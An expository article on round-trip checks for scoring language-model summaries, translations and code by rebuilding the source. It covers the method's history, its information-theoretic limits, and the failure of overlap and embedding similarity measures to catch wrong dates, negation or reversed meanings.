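# Round-trip checks of language-model outputs: scoring a summary, translation or program by rebuilding its source

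## How a round-trip check works

A round-trip check scores a language model's output, such as a summary, a translation or an explanation of computer code, when no correct answer is available for comparison. Evaluators usually grade such output by comparing it with a version that a person wrote, or by having a person read it. In a round-trip check, the evaluator has a model reconstruct the source text from the output, then measures how close the reconstruction is to the original. If a French translation of an English letter turns back into much the same English letter, the translation probably kept the meaning. This isn't certain, because a model can sometimes recover the original letter from a bad translation or fail to recover it from a good one.

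### The loop

The check starts with a *source*, such as an original article, letter or program. In the *forward step*, a model turns the source into the *output under test*, such as a summary, which the evaluator wants to grade. In the *backward step*, a model receives this output but not the source, and is instructed to write the text it came from, producing the *reconstruction*. A *similarity measure* then compares the reconstruction with the source and returns a number, often between 0 and 1.

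The backward step needs a fresh context. The same model often does both steps, and if it still had the conversation from the forward step, it could copy the source from its input. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), an experiment that applies an edit to documents and then the opposite edit, therefore runs each step in an independent session.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same source can give two different summaries, and two runs on the same summary can give two different reconstructions. A single trip is therefore a noisy measurement, and the score is an average over many. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, define it in a general form that fits any kind of text. With $x$ for the source, $y$ for the output, $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, $F$ for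 the forward model and $B$ for the backward model, it is

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(x)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim B(y)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(x, \hat{x})\big]\Big].$$

The forward model produces an output, the backward model reconstructs the source from it, and the score is the average similarity between the source and the reconstruction over all the outputs and reconstructions the models might produce. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the evaluator samples a few outputs, samples one or more reconstructions of each, and averages the similarities. Allamanis and colleagues mostly sampled three outputs per source and one reconstruction per output.

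The outer average runs over outputs, which means that $R(x)$ grades the *model* on that source. To grade one particular summary, the evaluator holds $y$ fixed and averages only over its reconstructions:

$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim B(y)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(x, \hat{x})\big].$$

The backward model appears in both formulas, so a poor score can come from a poor summary or from a backward model that is bad at rebuilding texts from good summaries. The evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

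### A museum notice

Here is a constructed example. The source is a notice on a museum's door:

> The museum reopens on 4 May after a two-year repair. Tickets cost 12 euros. Children under 10 enter free if an adult is with them.

Summary A is correct but leaves out the children: "The museum reopens on 4 May after two years of repairs; tickets cost 12 euros." A model that sees only this summary might write: "After a two-year repair, the museum will open again on 4 May. A ticket costs 12 euros."

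Summary B mentions everything but gets the date wrong: "The museum reopens on 14 May after a two-year repair. Entry is 12 euros, free for under-10s with an adult." The reconstruction might read: "The museum will reopen on 14 May after two years of repair work. Tickets cost 12 euros. Children under 10 get in free if they come with an adult."

Suppose the similarity measure is the share of the notice's facts that the reconstruction gets right, and suppose the notice holds five of them.

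| Fact in the notice | Rebuilt from Summary A | Rebuilt from Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| The museum reopens on 4 May | right | wrong (14 May) |
| The repair took two years | right | right |
| Tickets cost 12 euros | right | right |
| Children under 10 enter free | missing | right |
| An adult must be with them | missing | right |

Summary A scores 3/5, or 0.6, and Summary B scores 4/5, or 0.8. (If both were samples from one model, its estimated score on this source would be their average, 0.7.) Judged by score alone, B is better. But I think most people planning a visit would prefer A, because everything in it is true, whereas B would keep them away for the first ten days. If an evaluator accepted only summaries scoring above 0.7, B would be a *false pass*, a high score for a bad output, and A would be a *false fail*, a low score for a good one.

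Comparing each reconstruction with the notice reveals more than the score does. The comparison shows that the children were left out and the date is wrong, but not which step caused these errors, since the backward model could have introduced the wrong date itself. Here the evaluator can find out by reading the summary, but that would not work for a translation into a language the evaluator cannot read.

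### Faithfulness and coverage

The two summaries have different faults, which evaluators assess separately. *Faithfulness* means that the source supports everything the output says. *Coverage* is how much of the source's content, or of its important content, the output retains. Summary A is faithful but leaves out part of the notice, while Summary B covers the whole notice but is unfaithful on one point. *MILE-RefHumEval* (2026) has language models grade summaries directly, with a separate mark from 1 to 5 for each quality. The faithfulness mark goes down if the summary contradicts, misrepresents or invents details. The coverage mark depends on whether the summary keeps to the central points of the article.

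*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of unfaithfulness. A summary that announced a new museum café would contain an out-of-article error, because nothing in the notice confirms it. The date in Summary B is an entity error, the class for wrong names, numbers and subjects. "The museum reopens on 4 May *for* a two-year repair" is a relation error, because the entities are right but the preposition relates them wrongly. "Children under 10 may not enter" is a sentence error, because it contradicts the notice outright. Leaving the children out does not fall into any of these classes.

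An older definition by Hovy and Lin (1998), in *Automated Text Summarization and the SUMMARIST System*, combines both qualities. A summary must contain some of the information in the original "and not other, new, information". They propose two measurements. The compression ratio is the length of the summary divided by the length of the text. The retention ratio, which measures coverage, is the information in the summary divided by the information in the text. Neither ratio measures whether the summary adds new information, so a false date could go undetected.

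A false date and an omission both lower a round-trip score in the same way, because each leaves the reconstruction without a fact that the source contains. The evaluator can partly distinguish them by also measuring what share of the reconstruction's claims the source supports. That share is three out of three for Summary A and four out of five for Summary B, so A scores higher on this measure. However, the backward model may add claims of its own, which would be counted against the summary.

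A round trip can lose information even when neither step makes a mistake, and this is easiest to see when the source is a single number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 language models turn numbers between 0 and 100 into verbal expressions of probability and then turn the expressions back into numbers. Each model made 150 round trips, five for each of 30 random numbers. The score was the average distance between the original number and the returned one, with 0 being perfect. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average. A model that returned only $k$ different numbers would be off by at least $25/k$ on average, or 6.25 when $k$ is four. This holds even if the model uses every phrase correctly and consistently, because each phrase has to stand for a whole range of numbers. Similarly, a short summary of a long article can be accurate and still contain too little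 to rebuild the article.

### Why use it at all

Even a five-fact notice can easily mislead a round-trip check, but the method is still appealing, mostly because it requires less human work. Standard benchmarks for code-writing models need people to write the problem descriptions, solutions and tests, and Allamanis and colleagues complain that the results cover only a narrow range of real programming. HumanEval and MBPP, two of the best-known benchmarks, consist of introductory exercises. A round-trip check can start from any existing program.

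A *reference*, meaning an output written by a person and treated as correct, is sometimes bad. *SONAR* (2026), which deals with summaries of computer code, says the usual references are the developers' own documentation, which is not always available and is often noisy or of low quality. A good summary then loses marks for differing from a poor reference. In other cases there is no reference. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) uses round trips for translation and programming tasks that lack matched pairs of texts or reference outputs.

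Another option is to have a second model read the output and grade it. This works only as far as the second model can tell good outputs from bad, and no stronger model is available to grade the strongest one. A round-trip check doesn't need a model to grade the output, because the backward model only has to write a text from it. The check then compares two texts of the same kind, such as two English letters or two programs that should do the same thing. This comparison may still be hard, but it is a different task from judging a translation and often an easier one.

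Researchers usually test whether round-trip scores are useful by comparing them with an independent standard, such as experts' ratings. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's coefficient correlates the items' ranks instead of their raw scores, while Kendall's is the share of item pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

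### Where the idea comes from

People did round-trip checks by hand long before language models. The classic account is "Back-translation for cross-cultural research", a 1970 paper by the psychologist Richard Brislin, which grew out of work on Guam with students who spoke English and either Korean or one of eight Micronesian languages. *Back-translation* means translating a translation back into its original language. Brislin wanted to help researchers who gave the same questionnaire to people in several languages but could not read all those languages. One bilingual person translates the questions, another translates the result back without having seen the original, and the researcher compares the two versions in the original language. Brislin acknowledged that the idea was older. In 1963 a researcher named Fink, who could not find anyone to translate English into Lao, had survey questions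 translated from English through Thai into Lao and back by the same route.

Coulthard's (2013) thesis, *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, examines Brislin's paper closely and critically, and concludes that expert translators do not need back-translation. Brislin's paper itself says only that a match between the original and the back-translation *suggests* the translation is equivalent, and gives three reasons why it may not be. The two translators may both treat words such as "amigo" and "friend" as interchangeable when they do not quite correspond. The second translator may work out what a poor translation meant and correct it. Or the first may keep the grammar of the source language, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless to people who speak only the target language. Each of these can let a bad translation pass,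 and each has a counterpart when models do the translating. An automated check responds to a mismatch only by lowering a score, whereas in Brislin's procedure the researcher talked to both translators to find the error and could reword the original question if it would not translate well.

For summaries, Hovy and Lin proposed the *Shannon game*, named after a guessing game by the mathematician Claude Shannon. People try to recreate a text letter by letter, some after reading the text, some after reading only a summary and some after reading nothing. The number of wrong guesses indicates how much they learned from the summary. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2022) has a language model do the guessing. Programmers arrived at round trips separately, through property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that a program should always obey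 and a tool tries the rule on many random inputs. One of the first examples in *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) is that reversing a list twice returns the original list. *Exploring Round-trip Properties in Property-based Testing* (Liu, 2023) checks that a program is unchanged after being printed as text and read back in. Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) describe the general method as calling a function, then its inverse, and checking whether the result matches the input. Allamanis and colleagues took their score from this kind of testing.

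The term *cycle consistency* comes from research on images and means that a mapping followed by its inverse returns the starting point. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) wanted to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras without matching pairs, so they trained a second mapping from zebras to horses and penalized both mappings whenever an image came back changed. They illustrate the principle with a sentence translated from English to French and back, citing Brislin. In its strict form, the principle requires both mappings to be one-to-one, so that no two sources share an output. Reversing a list meets this condition, but summarizing does not, because a notice that lets children in free and a notice that charges them full price can both be shortened to Summary A.

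## Whether a faithful summary must let the source be recovered

Scoring a summary by rebuilding its source takes for granted that a good summary lets a reader work back to the original. *Q-learning with Language Model for Edit-based Unsupervised Summarization* (2020), which pairs a function that shortens sentences with one that restores them, adopts this as a hypothesis: the summary should contain enough information to guess the original contents. *Multi-Document Summarization using Distributed Bag-of-Words Model* (2017) assumes something weaker, that a good summary can reconstruct the *main* content. Applied to faithfulness, the strong version gives this argument:

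1. A faithful summary preserves the information in its source.
2. A capable reader can recover whatever information a summary preserves.
3. So if a capable reader cannot recover the source from a summary, the summary is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is false for almost every summary, and premise 2 is often false when the reader is a real language model.

### What faithfulness requires

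A faithful summary need not preserve much of its source, because faithfulness does not limit what a summary may leave out. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* state that a sentence stays consistent with the source even if it omits some or all of the specific details, or replaces a specific term with a broader one. For example, "The museum charges for entry" is a faithful summary of "Tickets cost 12 euros", but a reader could not recover the price from it.

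Premise 1 therefore confuses faithfulness with coverage, and it demands total coverage, which a summarizer shouldn't aim for. *BottleSum* (2019) makes this objection to training summarizers on how well the source can be rebuilt. Summarizing means forgetting everything except the relevant information, so keeping a tangential detail should count against a summary, but it can improve the reconstruction score.

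*Focus On Facts* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that rewarding summaries for retaining the source's facts can make their scores a poor measure of faithfulness. The experiment scored each summary by how close its embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's content, was to the source's. The test set, SummEval, has 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles with experts' ratings. With an ordinary embedding model, the scores had a weak Spearman correlation of 0.21 with the experts' ratings of consistency, SummEval's name for faithfulness. With a model trained to reward keeping nearly all the facts, the correlation fell to 0.02, probably because faithful summaries got lower scores for leaving things out. The experiment didn't rebuild the sources, but a round-trip score also rewards retention, so it can wrongly fail faithful summaries for the same reason.

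### How much a short summary can hold

Omission also puts a hard limit on recovery, because many sources end up with the same summary. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111. If every summary must be one character long, the best summarizer under the paper's scoring writes 0 for the text 0000 and 1 for the other three. No reader who sees a 1 can tell which of the three texts it came from. Each of the four texts gets its own summary only once summaries can be three characters long.

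For English text, the limit can be estimated in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. English carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. After "Tickets cost 12 eur", for example, a reader can predict the next two letters. Shannon got this figure from people's guesses of the next letter. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, got a similar figure by measuring how well a language model predicted 925 stories from Reddit.

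At one bit per character, a 6,000-character article holds about 6,000 bits and a 300-character summary of it holds about 300. That makes roughly $2^{6000}$ plausible articles and $2^{300}$ plausible summaries of these lengths, or an average of $2^{5700}$ articles for each summary.

A better backward model can't get around this. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that nobody can gain information about a source by processing a summary of it. Let $X$ be an article drawn at random, $Y$ its summary and $\hat{X}$ the reconstruction. Then

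$$I(X;\hat{X}) \;\le\; I(X;Y) \;\le\; H(Y).$$

$H(Y)$, the *entropy* of the summary, is the average number of bits it holds. $I(X;Y)$, the *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which reading the summary reduces uncertainty about the article:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

In the example, $H(X)$ is 6,000 bits and $I(X;Y)$ is at most 300, so at least 5,700 bits of uncertainty remain after someone reads the summary. The reconstruction therefore shares at most 300 bits with the article, or 5%, even if it is 6,000 characters long and reads perfectly. The same limit applies to the best human editor. The actual amount shared is lower, because some of the summary's bits encode choices of wording ("reopens" or "will open again") that carry no information about the article.

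One bit per character is an approximation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that web text and Wikipedia articles keep getting more predictable out to about 10,000 characters, so the later parts of a long article carry less information per character than the beginning. Even if the article carries only 0.7 bits per character and the summary carries 1.5, the summary can hold at most 450 of the article's 4,200 bits, or about 11%, which is still far too little to rebuild the article.

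A reconstruction can still look much better than 5% right, because similarity measures don't count bits. Given a summary that reports only the result of a football match, a backward model can write that the teams played two halves and that the winning manager was pleased. Both statements may match the article even though neither came from the summary. Anything the reconstruction gets right beyond what the summary contains comes from the model's general knowledge or from luck. If the model saw the article in training, it may also remember it, and then the inequality no longer applies, because the summary isn't its only route to the source. Evaluators can estimate how much guessing contributes by running the backward step without the summary, and then subtract the resulting score, called a *blind baseline*. *Fill in the BLANC* (2020) uses a similar comparison. Its measure, BLANC, is how much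 better a model performs a language task on the document's text when it also has the summary.

### What a model can get back out

Premise 2, that a capable reader can recover whatever a summary preserves, is true almost by definition for an ideal reader. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a good test for real models in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*. They shortened documents with grammatical rules, then had small language models (7 to 12 billion parameters) answer questions about them, either directly from the shortened text or from a different model's reconstruction of the full document.

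On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, models answered 62.5% of questions correctly from text cut to about two thirds of its length, but only 33.0% from reconstructions of the original made from that shortened text. The shortened text therefore contained many answers that were lost in reconstruction.

On LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations, the small models instead scored higher with the reconstructions (54.0%) than with the shortened texts (42.9%). The data-processing inequality implies that the reconstructions held no more information about the conversations than the shortened texts did. The small models may have handled complete sentences better than clipped ones, or the rebuilding model may have guessed well. Either way, a poor reconstruction is weak evidence that information is missing from the output, at least with models of this size.

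### Faithful or not, recoverable or not

A summary can be faithful without letting the source be recovered, and vice versa. The table gives a summary of the museum notice for each combination of the two properties, with the share of the notice's five facts that a backward model would restore if it only repeated what it read.

| | Recoverable | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The museum reopens on 4 May after a two-year repair. Tickets are 12 euros; under-10s are free with an adult." (1.0) | "The museum reopens on 4 May." (0.2) |
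| **Unfaithful** | The same summary, plus "A new café opens the same day." (1.0) | "The museum has closed for good." (0) |

"The museum reopens on 4 May" would make an excellent headline and is all that many readers want to know, but a round-trip check with a pass mark of 0.7 would reject it. The same check would give full marks to the summary with the invented café, because that summary still contains all five of the notice's facts. The café doesn't lower the score because, unlike a false date, it doesn't replace a true fact.

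To catch an unsupported detail such as the café, the evaluator also needs the reverse measure, the share of the reconstruction's claims that the source supports. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) uses this measure for explanations of certificates, which are formal records that a program can check. One model explains the certificate, and another rebuilds it from the explanation. The argument is that if the explanation mentions a state missing from the certificate, the rebuilt certificate will contain that state too, and the checking program will detect it.

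I think this argument is reasonable for certificates, provided the backward model copies any invented detail instead of dropping it. It is much weaker for short summaries of long articles. A 6,000-character reconstruction of a 300-character summary is mostly material the backward model made up, so one more invented detail from the summary would hardly change the score.

### When recovery is the right test

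A summary can be faithful and good without letting the source be fully recovered. Full recovery is necessary only if the output is supposed to keep everything. Recovering a particular fact is more informative. If the backward model restores a fact that it could not have produced without the output, the output must cover that fact, but this does not show that everything else in the output is true.

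Recovery also doesn't show that a person could use the output. A compressed file restores its source perfectly, but nobody can read it. Arda and Yener point out that classical compression theory compares only the reconstruction with the original, so the form of the compressed version doesn't matter. A summary's form matters a great deal because people read the summary itself.

The original argument is sound for tasks where losing information is a mistake, such as converting a table from one file format to another or rewriting a document in a way that should be fully reversible. If a capable backward model can't restore the table's contents, something probably went wrong. The argument applies to an edit that deletes material on purpose only if someone keeps a record of what was deleted.

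Translation comes close to requiring that the source be recoverable, because a translator should keep the meaning, though not the exact wording. Even a correct translation can lose a distinction that the target language doesn't mark. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so a backward model may have to guess which one the English original used.

### Asking only for the important content

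One fix is to test only whether the important parts can be recovered. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) hides key terms in the original document and has a model fill them in using the summary. The model also sees the rest of the document, so the summary doesn't need to contain enough to rebuild all of it.

In *Information-Theoretic Distillation for Reference-less Summarization*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2024) use a similar test for whether a summary captures the important content, and test faithfulness separately in the opposite direction. For faithfulness, they hide words in the summary and measure how much the source helps a model restore them. If the summary says "14 May" and the notice says 4 May, the notice won't help the model restore the hidden date. A shorter summary has to restore less of the source to pass the first test, but the pass mark for faithfulness is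 the same at every length, because being short doesn't justify making things up. This seems to me the right way to handle the two qualities.

Someone still has to decide what is important, and *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) treats this as a separate task from detecting omissions. Its method changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. If changing a ticket price, for example, makes no difference, the summary probably left the price out, but the test doesn't show whether the price should have been included.

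### Asking whether a task still gives the same result

Another fix is to define importance by what the reader will do with the summary. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) calls a summary good if a task gives the same result when performed on the summary as on the source. Its example is a political advisor's briefing, which succeeds if the politician makes the same decisions as after reading the full documents. A yes/no decision needs only one bit, so even a 300-bit summary can support it perfectly if it contains that bit.

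The difficulty is that a summarizer usually doesn't know what the task will be. Darrin and colleagues therefore prove bounds that apply to any classification task. If $P_e$ is the probability that the result changes, then, for the best possible predictor,

$$R^{-1}\big(I(X;Y)\big) \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; 1 - \kappa\, e^{I(X;Y)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the summaries, and $R^{-1}$ gives the lowest error rate that a given amount of information allows for the task. As mutual information rises, the upper bound falls and the lower bound falls or stays level. Their measure estimates $I(X;Y)$ from embeddings of many sources and their summaries, so it scores a summarizing system rather than a single summary.

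To test it, they ran automatic classifiers on news articles and on summaries written by various systems, and checked how often a summary's label differed from its article's. They also compared the embeddings of articles and summaries. The table shows how strongly three measures correlated with the results. BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using a language model's internal representations.

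| Task | Mutual information | BERTScore | BLANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Detecting ChatGPT's writing | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Policy classification | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Emotion | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Mutual information did fairly well, but BERTScore beat it on all four classification tasks. On SummEval, mutual information's Kendall correlations with experts' rankings of the systems were 0.53 for consistency and 0.54 for relevance, slightly below those of ROUGE-1, a simple count of words shared with a human-written summary (0.55 and 0.58). Darrin and colleagues say this comparison is not entirely fair, because they computed mutual information on summaries that the experts had not rated. They also warn that a summary can score highly because of patterns that people can't read.

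The definition seems more useful to me than the measure. If a summary is judged by the tasks it supports, it doesn't have to let readers recover the whole source. Estimating total mutual information partly brings that requirement back, because a summary scores higher for containing more information about the source, whether or not any reader needs it.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to systems in which a small model condenses documents for a larger one. On web pages, higher mutual information between document and summary was associated with lower perplexity (correlation −0.84), meaning that a model predicted the text better. The estimate compares how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is given the average document in a collection. With $N$ documents it can't exceed $\log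 N$, which is less than 7 bits for 100 documents. A summary can reach that ceiling just by making clear which document it came from, which is much easier than letting a reader rebuild the document.

When the small model's condensed text was at fault for a wrong final answer, it contained an incorrect answer in 36.3% of cases, contained no answer in 33.3%, and lacked necessary details in 30.4%. Failing a task therefore doesn't show whether the summary was unfaithful or just incomplete.

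A summary that passes the task isn't necessarily faithful either. A visitor who only wants to know whether the museum is open on 10 May gets the right answer from the summary with the invented café. *MaxIM* (2026) identifies this problem in models that learn to write running summaries for a later task. Many different histories lead to the same correct answer, so a model can add unsupported material without losing reward. The paper proposes also rewarding mutual information between the summary and the text the model wrote it from, which penalizes content that doesn't depend on that text.

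### Asking whether it helps this reader

Different readers need different things from the same source. *Does This Summary Answer My Question?* (2024) allows for this by scoring a summary on how well a model can use it, alone or with the source, to reconstruct the answer to the reader's question. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) also consider the reader's role and expertise. Information satisfaction is the extent to which a summary meets the need that sent a particular reader to the source. A researcher and a family doctor might ask the same question about a vaccine paper, but the researcher may need the statistics while the doctor needs to know which patients shouldn't have the vaccine.

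Cachola and colleagues first tested existing measures by altering summaries of scientific papers in five ways: adding irrelevant sentences, building the summary up one sentence at a time, lengthening it, shortening it, and rewriting it for a different audience. No measure passed every test it should have. BLANC's scores tended to fall as summaries became more complete (a correlation of −0.31, when a good measure would be near 1). They tended to rise when a model rewrote summaries for a different audience, though they should have fallen. I put less weight on the audience test because it involved only three kinds of reader, and a rewrite for experts isn't obviously worse than an abstract that was already for experts.

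They then recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions from their own work and chose between summaries of the papers retrieved. Across 420 comparisons, agreement between the measures and the volunteers ranged from −0.179 to 0.173, where 0 is chance. BLANC scored 0.018. Some of the measures were at a disadvantage because they needed a reference summary and received only the papers' titles. The language models acting as judges did not have this disadvantage but agreed with the volunteers no better.

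Cachola and colleagues also built two measures that take the reader's role and question into account, but both agreed with the volunteers slightly less often than chance. The researchers suspect that a model's predictions of what a reader needs differ from the reader's own view, and that counting relevant facts gives each one equal weight. Information satisfaction describes a summary's purpose better than recoverability does, but nobody yet has a reliable way to compute it.

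## Comparing the reconstruction with the original

For the museum notice, the similarity score was the share of five facts that the reconstruction got right. Somebody had to list those facts and check each one, which isn't practical for thousands of articles. Evaluators use automatic measures instead, and a badly chosen measure can give a false reconstruction a higher score than a true one.

### Characters and shared words

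*Exact match* is 1 if the reconstruction is identical to the source and 0 otherwise. It works for a file that should come back unchanged, but one extra space is enough to fail it. The *Levenshtein ratio* allows for small differences. It uses the edit distance $d$, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. With lengths in characters, it is

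$$\mathrm{sim}(x,\hat{x}) = 1 - \frac{d(x,\hat{x})}{\max(|x|,|\hat{x}|)}.$$

Other measures count shared words. If two texts have $M$ words in common, *ROUGE-1* recall is $M$ divided by the number of words in the source, and precision is $M$ divided by the number in the reconstruction. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score. With lengths now in words,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2M}{|x|+|\hat{x}|}.$$

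*ROUGE-L* uses the same formula, but $M$ is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. *BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, looks for matching phrases. If $p_n$ is the share of the reconstruction's $n$-word phrases that also occur in the source, then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1-|x|/|\hat{x}|}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

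The first factor lowers the score of a reconstruction that is shorter than the source. *chrF* is an F-score over short strings of characters, so "repair" and "repairs" count as a partial match.

Now suppose that one reconstruction of the museum notice copies it exactly, except that it has "14 May" instead of "4 May". Another gets all five facts right in different words:

> Following two years of repairs, the museum will open again on 4 May. Admission is 12 euros. Under-10s accompanied by an adult pay nothing.

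The notice has 25 words if "two-year" counts as one. The false copy shares 24 of them, so its ROUGE-1 score is 24/25, or 0.96. The paraphrase has 24 words but shares only ten with the notice (*the, museum, on, 4, May, is, 12, euros, an, adult*), so it scores 20/49, or 0.41.

| Measure | Copy with "14 May" | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts right | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
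| ROUGE-L | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | 0.89 | 0 |

All three overlap measures score the false copy higher than the accurate paraphrase. The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no four-word phrase with the notice, though many programs smooth the formula to avoid zeros for single sentences. The false copy has a Levenshtein ratio of 0.99 because it differs from the notice by one character. Swapping two names can leave the ROUGE-1 score unchanged. For example, "the ferry from Dover to Calais" and "the ferry from Calais to Dover" score 1 because they contain the same words.

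The same problem occurs with real translations. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". Its BLEU score was 15 out of 100, which ranked it 1,947th among 1,997 sentences.

### Vectors for words

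BERTScore handles paraphrase better because it doesn't need identical words. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. For recall, the measure pairs each word of the source with the most similar word in the reconstruction and averages the similarities. For precision, it does the same in the other direction. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are the words' vectors, scaled to length 1, then

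$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j.$$

Recall falls when the reconstruction leaves something out, precision falls when it adds something, and F1 combines the two as before. The measure can also give rare words more weight, so that "the" and "of" count for less. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) tested the measure on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgments better than existing measures did.

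Moon and colleagues' sentence about students gets a BERTScore of 97 out of 100 but ranks 1,033rd of 1,997, so about half the sentences scored higher. Raw scores bunch near the top of the scale, so a pass mark that seems strict may reject almost nothing.

BERTScore would probably also give a high score to the museum notice with the wrong date, because 24 of the 25 words have an exact match and the vector for "14" is likely to be close to the vector for some other number in the notice.

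### Same topic, different information

Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, measured how much different kinds of word pairs contribute to ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. They could do this because both metrics pair words from two texts and add up the weights of the pairs. The study's main data came from a 2008 summarization contest in which experts had marked every phrase in the summaries that expressed the same information. On average, only 25% of a summary's ROUGE-1 score and 15% of its BERTScore came from pairs of words in phrases with the same information.

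They then sorted the pairs by grammar. Pairs showing a shared topic, such as matching nouns and names, made up 70.6% of the ROUGE-1 score and 57.9% of BERTScore. Pairs showing shared information, where a verb matched along with its subject or object, made up 2.2% and 0.9%. Common words such as "the" account for much of the rest, and one pair can belong to several groups. On a set of news summaries, the figures for shared information were a little higher, at 6.7% and 3.2%. These figures are probably too low, because the grammatical test misses information in phrases such as "the Turkish journalist" and, under ROUGE, doesn't match "ran" with "sprinted". The experts' figures of 25% and 15% are better estimates but still small.

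Ten other measures did no better. Deutsch and Roth found that all ten correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 than with the *Pyramid Score*, an expert's count of shared information. Such measures can still agree well with people's overall ratings of summarizing systems, because bad systems often miss the topic. A score based only on matching noun phrases correlated at 0.79 with those ratings, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE-1.

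This is a bigger problem for round-trip checks than for the contest. A reconstruction of an article about a museum will nearly always be about the museum, so points for matching the topic are very weak evidence that the reconstruction kept the facts.

### One vector for the whole text

An embedding model turns an entire text into a single vector. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of two texts:

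$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embedding vectors point in the same direction. It is quick to compute and tolerates rewording, but it often misses small changes that reverse the meaning. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" under three embedding models and reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. Negation can lower the score even less in a long sentence. In an example about research grants, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 when "may be available" becomes "may very well be available", but 0.98 when the sentence is negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes such results to embeddings that mainly encode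 topic, which fits Deutsch and Roth's findings about word matching.

Embedding models also have difficulty with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and gave each a right and a wrong answer that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. They counted a model as correct if it placed the right answer's vector closer to the question's than the wrong answer's. Thirteen models averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models did slightly better than older types (56% against 51%), and with four-digit numbers the average was exactly 50%. The test is harder than a round-trip comparison in one way, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, not just that 4 and 14 differ.

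Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safeguard that is closer to a round-trip check. It is part of a working AI system, and it compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest score among them was 0.832. "Withhold the study drug", changed to "Administer the study drug", scored 0.96. The safeguard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites.

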